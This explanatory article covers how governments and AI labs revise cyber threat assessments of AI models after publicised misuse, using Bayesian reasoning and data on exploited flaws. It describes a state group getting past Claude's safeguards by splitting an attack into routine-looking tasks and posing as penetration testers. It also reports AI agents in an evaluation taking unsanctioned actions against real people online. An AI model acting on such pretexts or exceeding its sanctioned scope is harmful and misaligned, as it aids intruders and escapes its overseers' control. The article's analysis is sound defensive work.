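# How governments and AI labs reassess AI capabilities after publicised misuse incidents

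## What is being assessed, and who assesses it?

An AI threat assessment is a judgement of how much harm people could do with an AI system. Cyber security agencies, government testing institutes and AI labs (the companies that build the systems) publish these assessments and revise them often. Some revisions follow the release of a more capable model. Others come after the public learns that somebody used an existing model to cause harm, even though the model's capabilities may not have changed.

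Much of the argument concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program or in the way its owner has set it up, and exploits, which are the code or methods that take advantage of them. Both a program's owner and an intruder want to know where its vulnerabilities are. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs a project called DROMOS that searches government code with advanced AI models. Its pilot found hundreds of potential issues, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary of the agency's year by the trade association techUK. techUK adds that adversaries also increasingly use AI to find and exploit weaknesses. An official could give a model the same file and instruction as a criminal, but use the answer to write a repair rather than an exploit.

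Experiments have not settled whether such an ability mainly helps people who protect systems (the defensive reading) or attackers (the offensive reading). In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI models attack and repair software in five environments that had never been public, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. After a defender had stopped the first exploit, a different one succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals.

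General reasoning does not settle the matter either. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out in its October update that an attacker needs only one critical flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all. But an attacker usually has to take several steps and can be caught at any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the balance between attackers and defenders as partly a matter of choice, since it depends on who gets access to the models, what research is funded and what standards apply to the models' use.

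### The parts of a threat assessment

Risk analysts were breaking such judgements into parts well before the current AI models. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* for organisations that assess their own computer systems. The guide describes a threat source by its capability, intent and choice of targets. The source may start a harmful event, and vulnerabilities and security controls affect how likely that event is to do damage. Risk combines this likelihood with the size of the damage. For an AI model, the useful parts are capability, access, intent, the exposure of targets and the strength of safeguards.

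Capability is what a model can do without restrictions, while access is about who can use it and what skill and money they have. In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that in the near term only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, while most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Labs also control who gets access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) records that in April 2026 Anthropic gave a selected group of large US firms early use of its Claude Mythos Preview model, but not independent researchers who hunt for flaws on bug bounty platforms.

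Access and skill together determine uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with an AI system than with the other tools available to them. A model can give a beginner a great deal of uplift and still leave them far less dangerous than a professional.

Intent changes more slowly. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Exposure, meaning the condition of the targets, comes mainly from old faults that attackers can exploit without an AI model. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, citing the NCSC's annual review, reports that 88% of incidents among large organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services.

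Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access limits that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A jailbreak is a way around them, either for one forbidden behaviour (a narrow jailbreak) or for a whole class (a universal one). Labs can measure safeguards separately from capability. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was more capable than Sol but also harder to misuse by this measure, so the threat from it could be rated higher or lower than Sol's.

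A hypothetical calculation shows how a threat can grow while a model stays the same. Suppose 200 people with access to a model each try once to break into a company's network. The safeguards block 90% of the attempts, leaving 20. Half of these target companies that have installed recent security fixes, and all of them fail. The other ten target companies without the fixes, and 60% succeed, resulting in six break-ins. Then somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, and the safeguards block only half of the 200 attempts. Now 100 get through, 50 of them reach unprotected companies, and 30 succeed.

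The number of break-ins has risen fivefold, but the model still succeeds six times in ten against an unprotected company. The model's capability has stayed the same while the assessment of it has changed. Real assessors seldom have such precise figures. The NCSC, for example, uses graded terms of probability such as "likely" and "almost certainly". The quantities also affect one another, because news of a working jailbreak may tempt people who would otherwise not have tried.

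### Five reasons for a new rating

Imagine that an agency rates the threat to hospitals from a fictional model called Heron as moderate in March and as high in June. Any of these changes could explain it:

- The model changed. In May the developer released a new version, which can combine three small flaws into a complete break-in. The old version could exploit them only one at a time.
- The evidence about the model changed. A university team gave the same Heron more time and better tools, and it broke into a test network that had defeated it in March.
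- Its safeguards or availability changed. The developer put the model online for anyone to download, and users soon removed its refusals.
- The state of the defences changed. A supplier stopped issuing fixes for a program that runs the scanners in 300 hospitals.
- The standard changed. The agency decided to count any threat to patient care as high. Under the new rule, the March rating would have been high as well.

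The technology became more capable only in the case of the new version of Heron. In the university's case, the capability already existed in March, but nobody had noticed it. In the last case, the capability and the danger to hospitals are both unchanged, and the danger has only been given a new name.

Ordinary risk management already allows for several of these. ICANN's *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, which outlines NIST's method, lists new findings on how well security controls work and changes to the systems themselves among the grounds for an update. Availability is a less familiar factor, and it matters to defenders as well as attackers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, considers a country whose adversaries attack with the most advanced models while its own defenders can't get equivalent ones because of price, infrastructure or another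 state's export decision. The threat to that country would rise even if the attackers' tools did not improve.

The same five changes can also lower a rating. Hospitals may install fixes, developers may repair safeguards, and a second team may fail to reproduce an alarming test result.

### The assessors

Intelligence and cyber agencies publish estimates of future threats and alerts about pressing ones. The NCSC bases its estimates on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. When the British minister Pat McFadden presented the May 2025 estimate, he described this as "declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance to which GCHQ belongs, issued an alert warning that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. By September software makers had issued fixes at record rates,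 but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

Agencies can also see what happens to victims. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026 and gave support in 337 cases. Such records can be used to check laboratory results. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* notes that no use of AI the NCSC observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. But the records are incomplete, since victims do not report every attack and the traces of a break-in may not show whether the intruder used AI. Outsiders cannot check the classified part of an estimate.

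Government testing institutes run experiments on the models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, publishes evaluations of what a model did under stated conditions. For one evaluation, it built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, called Zero Energy. The range imitates a company that does sensitive research. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login details. It has to find its own route to administrative control of the research systems, because AISI did not plant one.

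GPT-6.2 Astra passed the UK's hardest cybersecurity test in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra passed in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never passed. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Unlike an agency that counts victims, AISI can repeat the same attack a dozen times, compare models on equal terms and, with the developer's cooperation, test them with their cyber safeguards off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear that results obtained with safeguards off do not describe the public versions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other caveats, including that no security team was watching the network, a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position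 than AISI intended, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The test provides strong evidence about capability but almost none about access, intent or safeguards.

Evidence about a model's capabilities can change even when the model does not. The private testing firm Irregular examined GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the observed capabilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had taken over a hardened network in every run it finished. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the targets differed and AISI had turned off one of the Windows protections in its test. It is more likely that a different test brought out more of what GPT-6 Astra could already do than that the model became more dangerous over the autumn.

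Assessors also rely on one another's work. On 1 December, the day AISI published, NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, told organisations in the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He also said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. NCSC staff had helped to review the design of the range. The two agencies' warnings rested largely on the same experiment, so treating them as independent would count the same evidence twice.

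AI labs publish system cards and similar safety documents, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. They also announce decisions about capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance in a lab's safety policy, at which stronger protections become necessary. Some labs also report on the accounts they have banned for misuse.

Labs have evidence that nobody else has, because they can see the requests people send to their models and which accounts send them. OpenAI, for instance, trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A testing institute has no such users to observe, and an agency normally learns of them only if the lab passes the information on. But a lab cannot see what a user does with the model's answer elsewhere, or how people use a downloaded model on their own machines. A lab is also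 judging its own product. A high rating can delay a sale, but it can also advertise how powerful the product is, so it is hard to say whether commercial interest favours a high or a low rating.

### The events that prompt a reassessment

News reports tend to run together four kinds of event that bear on different parts of an assessment.

In a misuse incident, a person or group uses an AI system to cause or attempt harm. The incident is direct evidence of intent and access, and often of a failed safeguard. It is weaker evidence about capability, because a skilled intruder might have succeeded without the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites threat-intelligence reports of AI use in credential theft, automated scanning and attacks through software suppliers, and finds that AI has so far mostly made existing methods faster or increased their scale. It also warns that a rise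 in recorded attacks could result from better detection.

A researcher's demonstration, such as AISI's Zero Energy test or a published jailbreak, shows what is possible when a cooperative expert sets up the conditions, but leaves open how often criminals will try the same thing and what resistance they would meet. Operators of real networks may be watching for attacks, and an attacker would have to get past the safeguards that AISI switched off for its test.

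In a capability announcement, a developer or government makes a claim about what a model can do, sometimes before outsiders can use it. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of the two cyber thresholds it discussed. This is a weaker claim than saying that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI added that Astra had played no part in the recent attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Readers could easily have linked the announcement to the attack, but any explanation of why assessments rose that summer has to treat them separately.

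When an AI agent causes harm unprompted, no human intended that harm. (An agent is a model that takes actions by itself, such as running programs or using websites.) AISI had such a case in July 2026. It had run a cyber security challenge 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in 10 of those runs an agent, without being asked, took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

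The episode is evidence about how agents behave and how well their operators contain them, but it leaves open whether criminals can get the same behaviour on demand. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor runs in real time, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These measures changed the test conditions but did not alter the models.

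## When should an incident change the reading of a capability?

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and then breaks in. The break-in proves that the model can help attackers, but not that it helps them more than defenders. To judge whether it does, an assessor needs some idea of what makes a capability more useful for attack or defence, and of how much one incident should change their view.

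### A race for one flaw

A simple race shows how the same ability can favour either side. Defenders and attackers start looking for the same flaw on the same day. The defenders find it on day d and then need r days to install a repair. The attackers can exploit it from day a. The system is open to attack for this many days:

max(0, d + r − a)

The "max" is there because exposure cannot be negative. If the repair is in place before the attackers are ready, the result is zero.

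In a hypothetical example, defenders find a flaw on day 60, attackers can exploit it from day 80, and the repair takes 30 days. The repair is in place on day 90, so the system is open to attack for 10 days. If an AI model makes both sides' searches ten times faster but does not speed up repairs, the defenders find the flaw on day 6 and the attackers can exploit it from day 8. The repair is not in place until day 36, so the system is open to attack for 28 days.

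The model has sped up the defenders' and the attackers' searches by the same factor. The defenders still find the flaw first, but their lead has shrunk from 20 days to two. The 20-day lead covered most of the time needed to repair the flaw.

Next, suppose the developer gives defenders the model 30 days before anyone else, which was the idea behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing in April 2026. The attackers' exploit is now ready on day 38, two days after the repair, so the system is never open to attack. This assumes that the attackers sit idle for those 30 days. If they search with their old tools instead, they will have done three-eighths of the work when they get the model, so they will finish on day 35 and have one day to attack before the repair.

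| Illustrative case | Defenders find the flaw (d) | Attackers can exploit it (a) | Repair takes (r) | Days open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 60 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Both searches ten times faster | 6 | 8 | 30 | 28 |
| The same, with defenders 30 days ahead | 6 | 38 | 30 | 0 |
| Searches and repair ten times faster | 6 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Attackers ahead, ordinary search | 80 | 60 | 30 | 50 |
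| Attackers ahead, both searches ten times faster | 8 | 6 | 30 | 32 |

The model's capability is the same in the second and third rows, but an official who saw only the second would read it as offensive, and one who saw only the third would read it as defensive. In the bottom two rows, where attackers would have found the flaw first anyway, faster search on both sides shortens the exposure from 50 days to 32. As search gets faster still, exposure approaches the 30 days that the repair takes, so beyond a certain point faster repair matters more than better search.

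Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, uses almost the same formula. His exposure window is the repair time minus the time between a flaw's discovery and a reliable exploit, with a minimum of zero. AI shortens the time to an exploit. He also adds a queue, which the simple race lacks. If a model finds flaws faster than a security team can deal with them, each flaw waits longer for its repair, so r in the race would no longer stay at 30 days.

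Faghani simulated 260 connected systems in which flaws were discovered up to ten times faster than normal. At eight times the normal rate, in a network built around a few busy hubs, doubling the repair capacity left about 0.33 unresolved flaws per system. Weakening the links between systems, without faster repair, left 0.88. Faghani's risk score was also lower with faster repair (0.66 against 0.83), although according to the paper's abstract, weaker links have the greater effect in networks of this kind. Faghani chose the parameters himself, so the simulation shows how a backlog of flaws could raise risk, but it is not evidence that this has happened.

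Defenders can improve their patching enough and still lose ground if they find flaws too slowly. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) describes such a case, using a model that treats flaws as a queue that attracts growing numbers of attackers.

The 30 days in the example may be too few. *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (2026) cites an empirical study by Pan and colleagues in which attackers' window during repair, which opens when someone first reports the flaw to the developer, lasted more than 30 days for over half of the flaws. After the developer writes a fix, owners still have to install it. *Aftershock* (2026) follows Linux kernel fixes on their way to Android phones. For the flaws it covers, most of the delay came between Google's shared Android kernel and its Pixel phones.

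A published fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do this, notes that the work has traditionally taken experts days or weeks, while even critical systems may stay unpatched for months or years after a fix is available. Suppose a developer releases a fix on day 20, an attacker needs five days to turn it into an exploit, and a hospital installs it on day 50. The hospital is open to attack for 25 days, even though the attacker never searched for the flaw.

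The race also covers only one flaw at a time and assumes that both sides will find it. A day of exposure counts the same at a hospital as at a bakery, regardless of whether any attacker would target either.

Early access has had one real test so far. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* found that firms given early access to Claude Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese firms that could not use it. They repaired reported flaws as quickly as before, and the number of their flaws that attackers exploited did not change. This counts somewhat against Faghani's backlog, but only for disclosed flaws. Anthropic reported that its partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, while the study's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month, so there may well be a backlog that outsiders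 cannot count.

### From one flaw to many

Scholars of war have argued for decades about the offence-defence balance, roughly how easy it is to attack compared with defending. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define it as how much an attacker has to spend on forces to take territory, compared with what the defender has spent on holding it. They were answering critics who said the idea had no agreed definition and couldn't be measured.

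The definition of the offence-defence balance is no more settled in cyber security. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), people use the term for how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do, or how difficult they are. The paper suggests that asking which side the balance favours overall is probably not useful, and that it is better to ask how to push it towards defence.

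Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, narrow the question by defining the offence-defence balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. The same AI model could then favour defence at a bank but attack at a small clinic. They also question the assumption that a fixed ratio of spending decides the outcome. If $3 million of attack is just enough to overcome $1 million of defence, $6 million may not be just enough to overcome $2 million.

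To see what happens when both sides invest more, they consider zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders do not. Suppose a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defenders find D. If each side's finds are a random draw, the number that only the attacker knows is on average:

A × (N − D) / N

If a piece of software has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 20, the attacker can expect to have 16 zero days, or flaws the defender has missed. If better tools let each side find 50, the expected number rises to 25. It falls back to 16 when each side finds 80, and to zero when each finds all 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. At first, extra effort mostly turns up flaws that the other side has missed. Later, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, so the attacker has few left to exploit.

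Better AI tools would act like extra effort on both sides, so they might help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run. But nobody knows how many flaws a large system contains, so it is hard to tell whether a new model takes the two sides from finding 20 flaws to 50 or from 50 to 80. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws, but software companies add them with every release, and defenders would have to find them faster than the companies create them.

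The assumption of random draws also matters, because two sides using the same model may find the same flaws. In the example with 50 finds each, the attacker would have 25 zero days if the two sets were unrelated and none if they were identical. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore conclude that more overlap favours the defenders. They trace an older, opposing argument to the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that a flaw a defender finds is unlikely to be one an attacker has already found, so searching for flaws does little to reduce the attacker's supply. The best data available in 2019 supported him but did not settle the matter.

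Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as harmless once both attackers and defenders have found it, as if repairs were instant. These shared flaws are the ones attackers race to exploit before owners install repairs. If AI increases the overlap between the flaws each side finds, attackers will have fewer flaws that defenders don't know about, but security will depend more on how quickly owners install repairs.

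Some owners hardly invest in defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that a long-run advantage for defenders matters only if companies spend money on defence. *Sovereign by necessity?* applies the same concern to countries, some of which may face attackers with better AI tools but be unable to adopt AI defences. An average across all defenders would hide these companies and countries.

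Publicity can also shift the balance between attackers and defenders, because other criminals and defenders can both read an account of how somebody misused a model. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine what determines which side gains more from a publication. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have learned the method anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it. Defenders' gains depend on whether a good solution exists and how much it costs to spread.

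Shevlane and Dafoe think software does well by these standards. A developer can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically, and attackers had a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. They contrast this with a researcher's 2003 account of how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete solution was to replace the whole lock system. They also mention criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. A company cannot easily stop its staff from recognising people by their voices.

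For this reason they warn against applying the habits of software security to every kind of AI misuse. Their view of software depends on fixes spreading quickly, and the delays in *CyberBinGym* and *Aftershock* make it look too optimistic for phones and critical systems. A reasonable assessor would start with a probability that a new cyber capability favours offence or defence, and say which systems that probability refers to, because there is no good reason to start with a firm reading either way.

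### How far one incident should move an opinion

An agency can use Bayes' rule to combine an earlier opinion with a new event. In its odds form, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the event if the claim is true ÷ probability of the event if the claim is false)

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the event is if the claim is true than if it is false.

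This example returns to Heron, the fictional model whose threat to hospitals an agency had to rate. The probabilities are again invented. Before any incident, the agency thinks there is a 20% chance that Heron gives attackers a material net advantage, meaning that it helps them clearly more than it helps defenders.

In the first case, a criminal uses Heron to break into a hospital through a flaw for which a fix and free exploit code have been available for two years. Criminals were doing this before Heron existed. The agency thinks there was a 0.9 chance of such an incident if the claim is true, and 0.6 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying the old odds of 0.25 by 1.5 gives 0.375, a probability of about 27%.

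In the second case, an amateur uses Heron to break into a hospital that has installed every fix and has staff watching its network. Heron itself found the flaws, which nobody had known about. The agency again puts the chance of this at 0.9 if the claim is true, but at only 0.1 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 9, which raises the odds to 2.25 and the probability to about 69%.

Both incidents could appear under the same headline about a hospital and an AI model, and they are equally likely if the claim is true. The difference between 27% and 69% comes entirely from how often each kind of incident would happen if the claim were false. This is easy to forget when an incident is frightening.

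How much an incident should change the reading of a capability depends partly on how many people use the model. Suppose that, if the claim is false, each user has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a publicised incident during the year. With 100,000 users, the chance of at least one incident is about 10%. With a million it is 63%, and with five million it is over 99%. At that scale, an incident is almost certain whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the agency should keep its probability for the claim near 20%. To learn more, it would have to study how many incidents there were and how serious they were.

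The agency also has to be willing to move in the other direction. If there was a 0.9 chance of the first kind of incident with the claim true and 0.6 with it false, the chances of a year without one were 0.1 and 0.4. A quiet year therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, and the agency's estimate should drop from 20% to about 6%. An agency that raises its estimate after incidents but never lowers it after quiet periods will drift upwards whatever the truth is. (This only works if somebody would have noticed an incident.)

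Three separate incidents of the first kind would raise the estimate to about 46%, provided they would be independent of one another whether the claim is true or false. Three newspaper articles about one incident would leave it at 27%. A wave of copycat incidents would put it somewhere in between, because the later criminals acted partly on news of the first.

The same event can also be weak evidence for one claim and strong evidence for another. Suppose the agency was 80% confident that Heron's safeguards reliably block requests to attack hospitals. It had put the chance of an incident like the old-flaw break-in at 10% if the safeguards were reliable and 90% if they were not. After the break-in, its confidence should fall to about 31%, even though the break-in barely changes its view of who benefits from Heron. If the agency responds by raising one overall threat level, its readers can't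 tell which of these views changed.

Nobody can look up the true values of such probabilities, so reasonable people will disagree about them. If another agency put the chance of the first incident if the claim were false at 0.3 instead of 0.6, it would arrive at 43% instead of 27%. The calculation lets the two agencies see what they disagree about. In this example, it is how common such break-ins were without Heron, which police records could help them estimate.

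### Which incidents become public

An incident becomes public only if someone detects it and someone publishes it, so the probabilities in Bayes' rule must be the probabilities of a published report. Suppose Heron's developer starts monitoring accounts and announcing the misuse it finds. The chance of hearing about the second kind of incident if the claim is false might rise from 0.1 to 0.4, while the chance if it is true stays at 0.9. After the same report, the probability that the claim is true would then be 36% instead of 69%.

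The number of flaws recorded as exploited depends heavily on who is looking for attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* compares flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 in the products of large US firms and of Chinese firms. Within 90 days of publication, there was evidence that attackers had exploited 1.8% of the US firms' flaws and 0.6% of the Chinese firms', a threefold difference. By October 2026 the figures were 2.4% and 1.6%, a 1.5-fold difference.

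Much of the early gap came from slow detection. For exploited flaws in the Chinese products, many of them in routers and cameras, the first evidence of exploitation appeared a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the same day for the US firms. The US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, which focuses on the government's own networks, lists 72% of the exploited US flaws and 6% of the exploited Chinese ones, so anyone relying on it would badly underestimate attacks on Chinese products.

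The dates in public records can also mislead. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) compiled records of when flaws were repaired and exploited. For 307 flaws, the first evidence of a repair came before the first evidence of exploitation, by a median of 188 days. Most of the exploitation dates are the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and attackers may have been using it long before, so the gap may overstate the defenders' lead.

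*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces data from the Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, showing that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation is falling towards zero. The tracker's mix of sources has changed over time, so the exact values differ between versions. The paper accepts that the fall is real but adds that the data do not prove AI caused it, so the trend alone is not enough to judge what a particular model can do.

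Whether a detected incident becomes public depends partly on who would benefit from disclosing it. A hospital that admits to a break-in may lose patients' trust, while a security company that reports the same break-in may win customers. An AI lab may want to show that it catches criminals. These motives don't make a report false, but an incident that embarrasses everybody involved is less likely to be made public.

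Successful defence leaves even less of a trace. If a technician uses Heron to repair a flaw that criminals would have exploited, there is no break-in and no headline. Incidents therefore provide evidence about only one side of any claim that a capability helps attackers or defenders more. The flaws that firms disclose are a partial record of the defenders' side, but few people outside the profession read them.

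Reports can also gain authority as others repeat them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an informal blog post by the AI Incident Database, which collects media reports of harm involving AI. The post called fraud using deepfakes, or AI-made imitations of real people, "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study".

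Abraham and colleagues borrow their approach from public health, where officials have long had to act on incomplete counts. A rise in recorded cases of an illness may mean that it is spreading faster, that the population has grown, or that doctors are testing more people. Likewise, a rise in AI incidents may mean that each use of AI has become more dangerous, that people are using AI more, or that journalists are paying closer attention. One cannot tell which from the count alone. Calculating the risk per use requires a denominator, such as the number of users or miles driven.

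Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check incident counts against more complete records. California requires companies that test such cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with a database of incidents reported in the media. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state's records had as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. Allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a statistically significant correlation.

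They also sorted each month into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid growth to "rare and mitigated". The phases based on media reports matched those based on official records 15% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. An official who followed only the news would have known little about when collisions were becoming more or less common.

Incident counts should also be compared with mileage. The number of media-reported incidents stayed about the same between late 2020 and late 2024, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growth in driving, rather than worse safety, explains the incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant, so the data are also compatible with no change per mile. This comparison is possible only because the companies had to report their mileage.

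The researchers correct the counts for late reporting, divide them by a measure of use, and adjust them for media attention. Experts who know the technology then judge which phase it is in, because the statistics alone did so poorly. A good measure of use is often missing. For deepfakes, the researchers had to estimate use from the number of people who had marked eight deepfake programs as favourites on the software site GitHub. For cyber attacks, analysts would need to know how many people ask a model for help with attacks and how often they succeed, but labs hold only part of this information.

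A figure with a denominator can still mislead. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* found that the share of the early-access firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The share fell because the early-access firms were disclosing many more flaws that no attacker was using. The number of exploited flaws was unchanged relative to other large companies outside China. Supporters and sceptics of the defensive reading could therefore each find a figure to quote in the study.

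### What had earlier evaluations already shown?

In real cases, where nobody has written down probabilities in advance, a simpler test is whether the incident revealed something that earlier evaluations had not. If testers had already seen a model break into similar networks, the agency's earlier opinion should have taken that into account, and a criminal using the model to do the same adds little to what is known about its capability.

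The break-in through the two-year-old flaw would not meet the test for changing the reading of Heron's capability if evaluators had already seen Heron exploit old flaws. The amateur's break-in would meet it if Heron had failed against well-defended networks in every earlier evaluation, even if it failed only because it lacked time or good tools.

The test has to be applied separately to capability, access, intent, exposure and safeguards, because an incident can pass it for one and not for another. Suppose criminals used the public version of GPT-6 Astra to take over a real company's hardened network. AISI's Zero Energy test had already shown the ability itself, but the incident would show that the model could do this despite its safeguards and against staff who were trying to stop it. An agency would have good reason to revise those parts of its assessment.

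An incident should change the reading of a capability when it provides new evidence of what a model can do. Checking whether the evidence is new requires a dated record of earlier evaluations. Almost anyone can find an old sentence that seems to have predicted an incident, so an earlier evaluation should count only if it describes the same model, or a weaker one, doing a comparable task. It also matters who had seen the results. A lab may have tested an ability months before an incident exposed it and kept the findings private. If the lab and the government both raise their ratings the week of the incident, only the government can point to new evidence about capability.

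A revised capability rating may be correct even if the incident that prompted it added no new evidence. For example, an agency might ignore a sound evaluation in March, then take it seriously in June after such a break-in. The June rating could be right, but the agency could have published it in March. It would take separate evidence to show whether fear, politics or inattention caused the delay.

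## What did the AI-run espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 change?

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to run much of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. For most of the previous two years, AI companies had reported that their models saved attackers time but helped them little otherwise. Because the group used a product that was already on the market, the campaign is a good test of whether a misuse incident can justify reassessing an existing model.

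### What companies had reported before

In February 2024, OpenAI closed the accounts of five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups had mostly looked up public information, translated texts, found coding errors and run basic coding tasks. Earlier tests by OpenAI and outside experts had found that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work beyond what attackers could do with public tools that did not use AI. The five cases were consistent with this finding, so OpenAI had no reason to revise it.

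Microsoft, which had worked on the same investigation, described AI as "another productivity tool" for attackers in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), published the same day. It added that neither company had yet seen particularly novel attacks that relied on AI.

Google came to much the same view in January 2025, when its analysts wrote that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google Gemini AI Successfully Defends Against Hackers*). TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had misused Google's Gemini chatbot but had not found new techniques or vulnerabilities with it.

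Two reports later in 2025 described attackers using AI for more than saving time. In August, Anthropic published a case it called "vibe hacking", in which an attacker used Claude during break-ins. The attacker had got into the victims' networks through compromised remote connections, and people still directed the work closely.

On 5 November, Google announced that attackers were no longer using AI only to work more productively, but were also using new kinds of malware that call on an AI model while running. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes four such programs, two of which Google had seen in real operations. A Russian state group had used one of them against Ukraine. Another, which prompted Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would miss it, was unfinished and could not yet break into anything. Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group,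 was more cautious, writing that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware.

Google published this eight days before Anthropic's announcement, so the publicity around the Chinese campaign can't explain Google's change of view. Anthropic shared details with other labs, so Google may have heard of the campaign privately, but Google's two main examples dated from June.

### How the campaign worked

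Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025 and labelled the group behind it GTG-1002. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Over the ten days after it noticed the operation, it banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

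The group had built a software framework around Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run programs by itself. After a person chose a target, the framework divided the attack into small jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so that each job looked like routine technical work. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude explored the targets' networks, looked for vulnerabilities, tried to exploit them, collected login details and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value.

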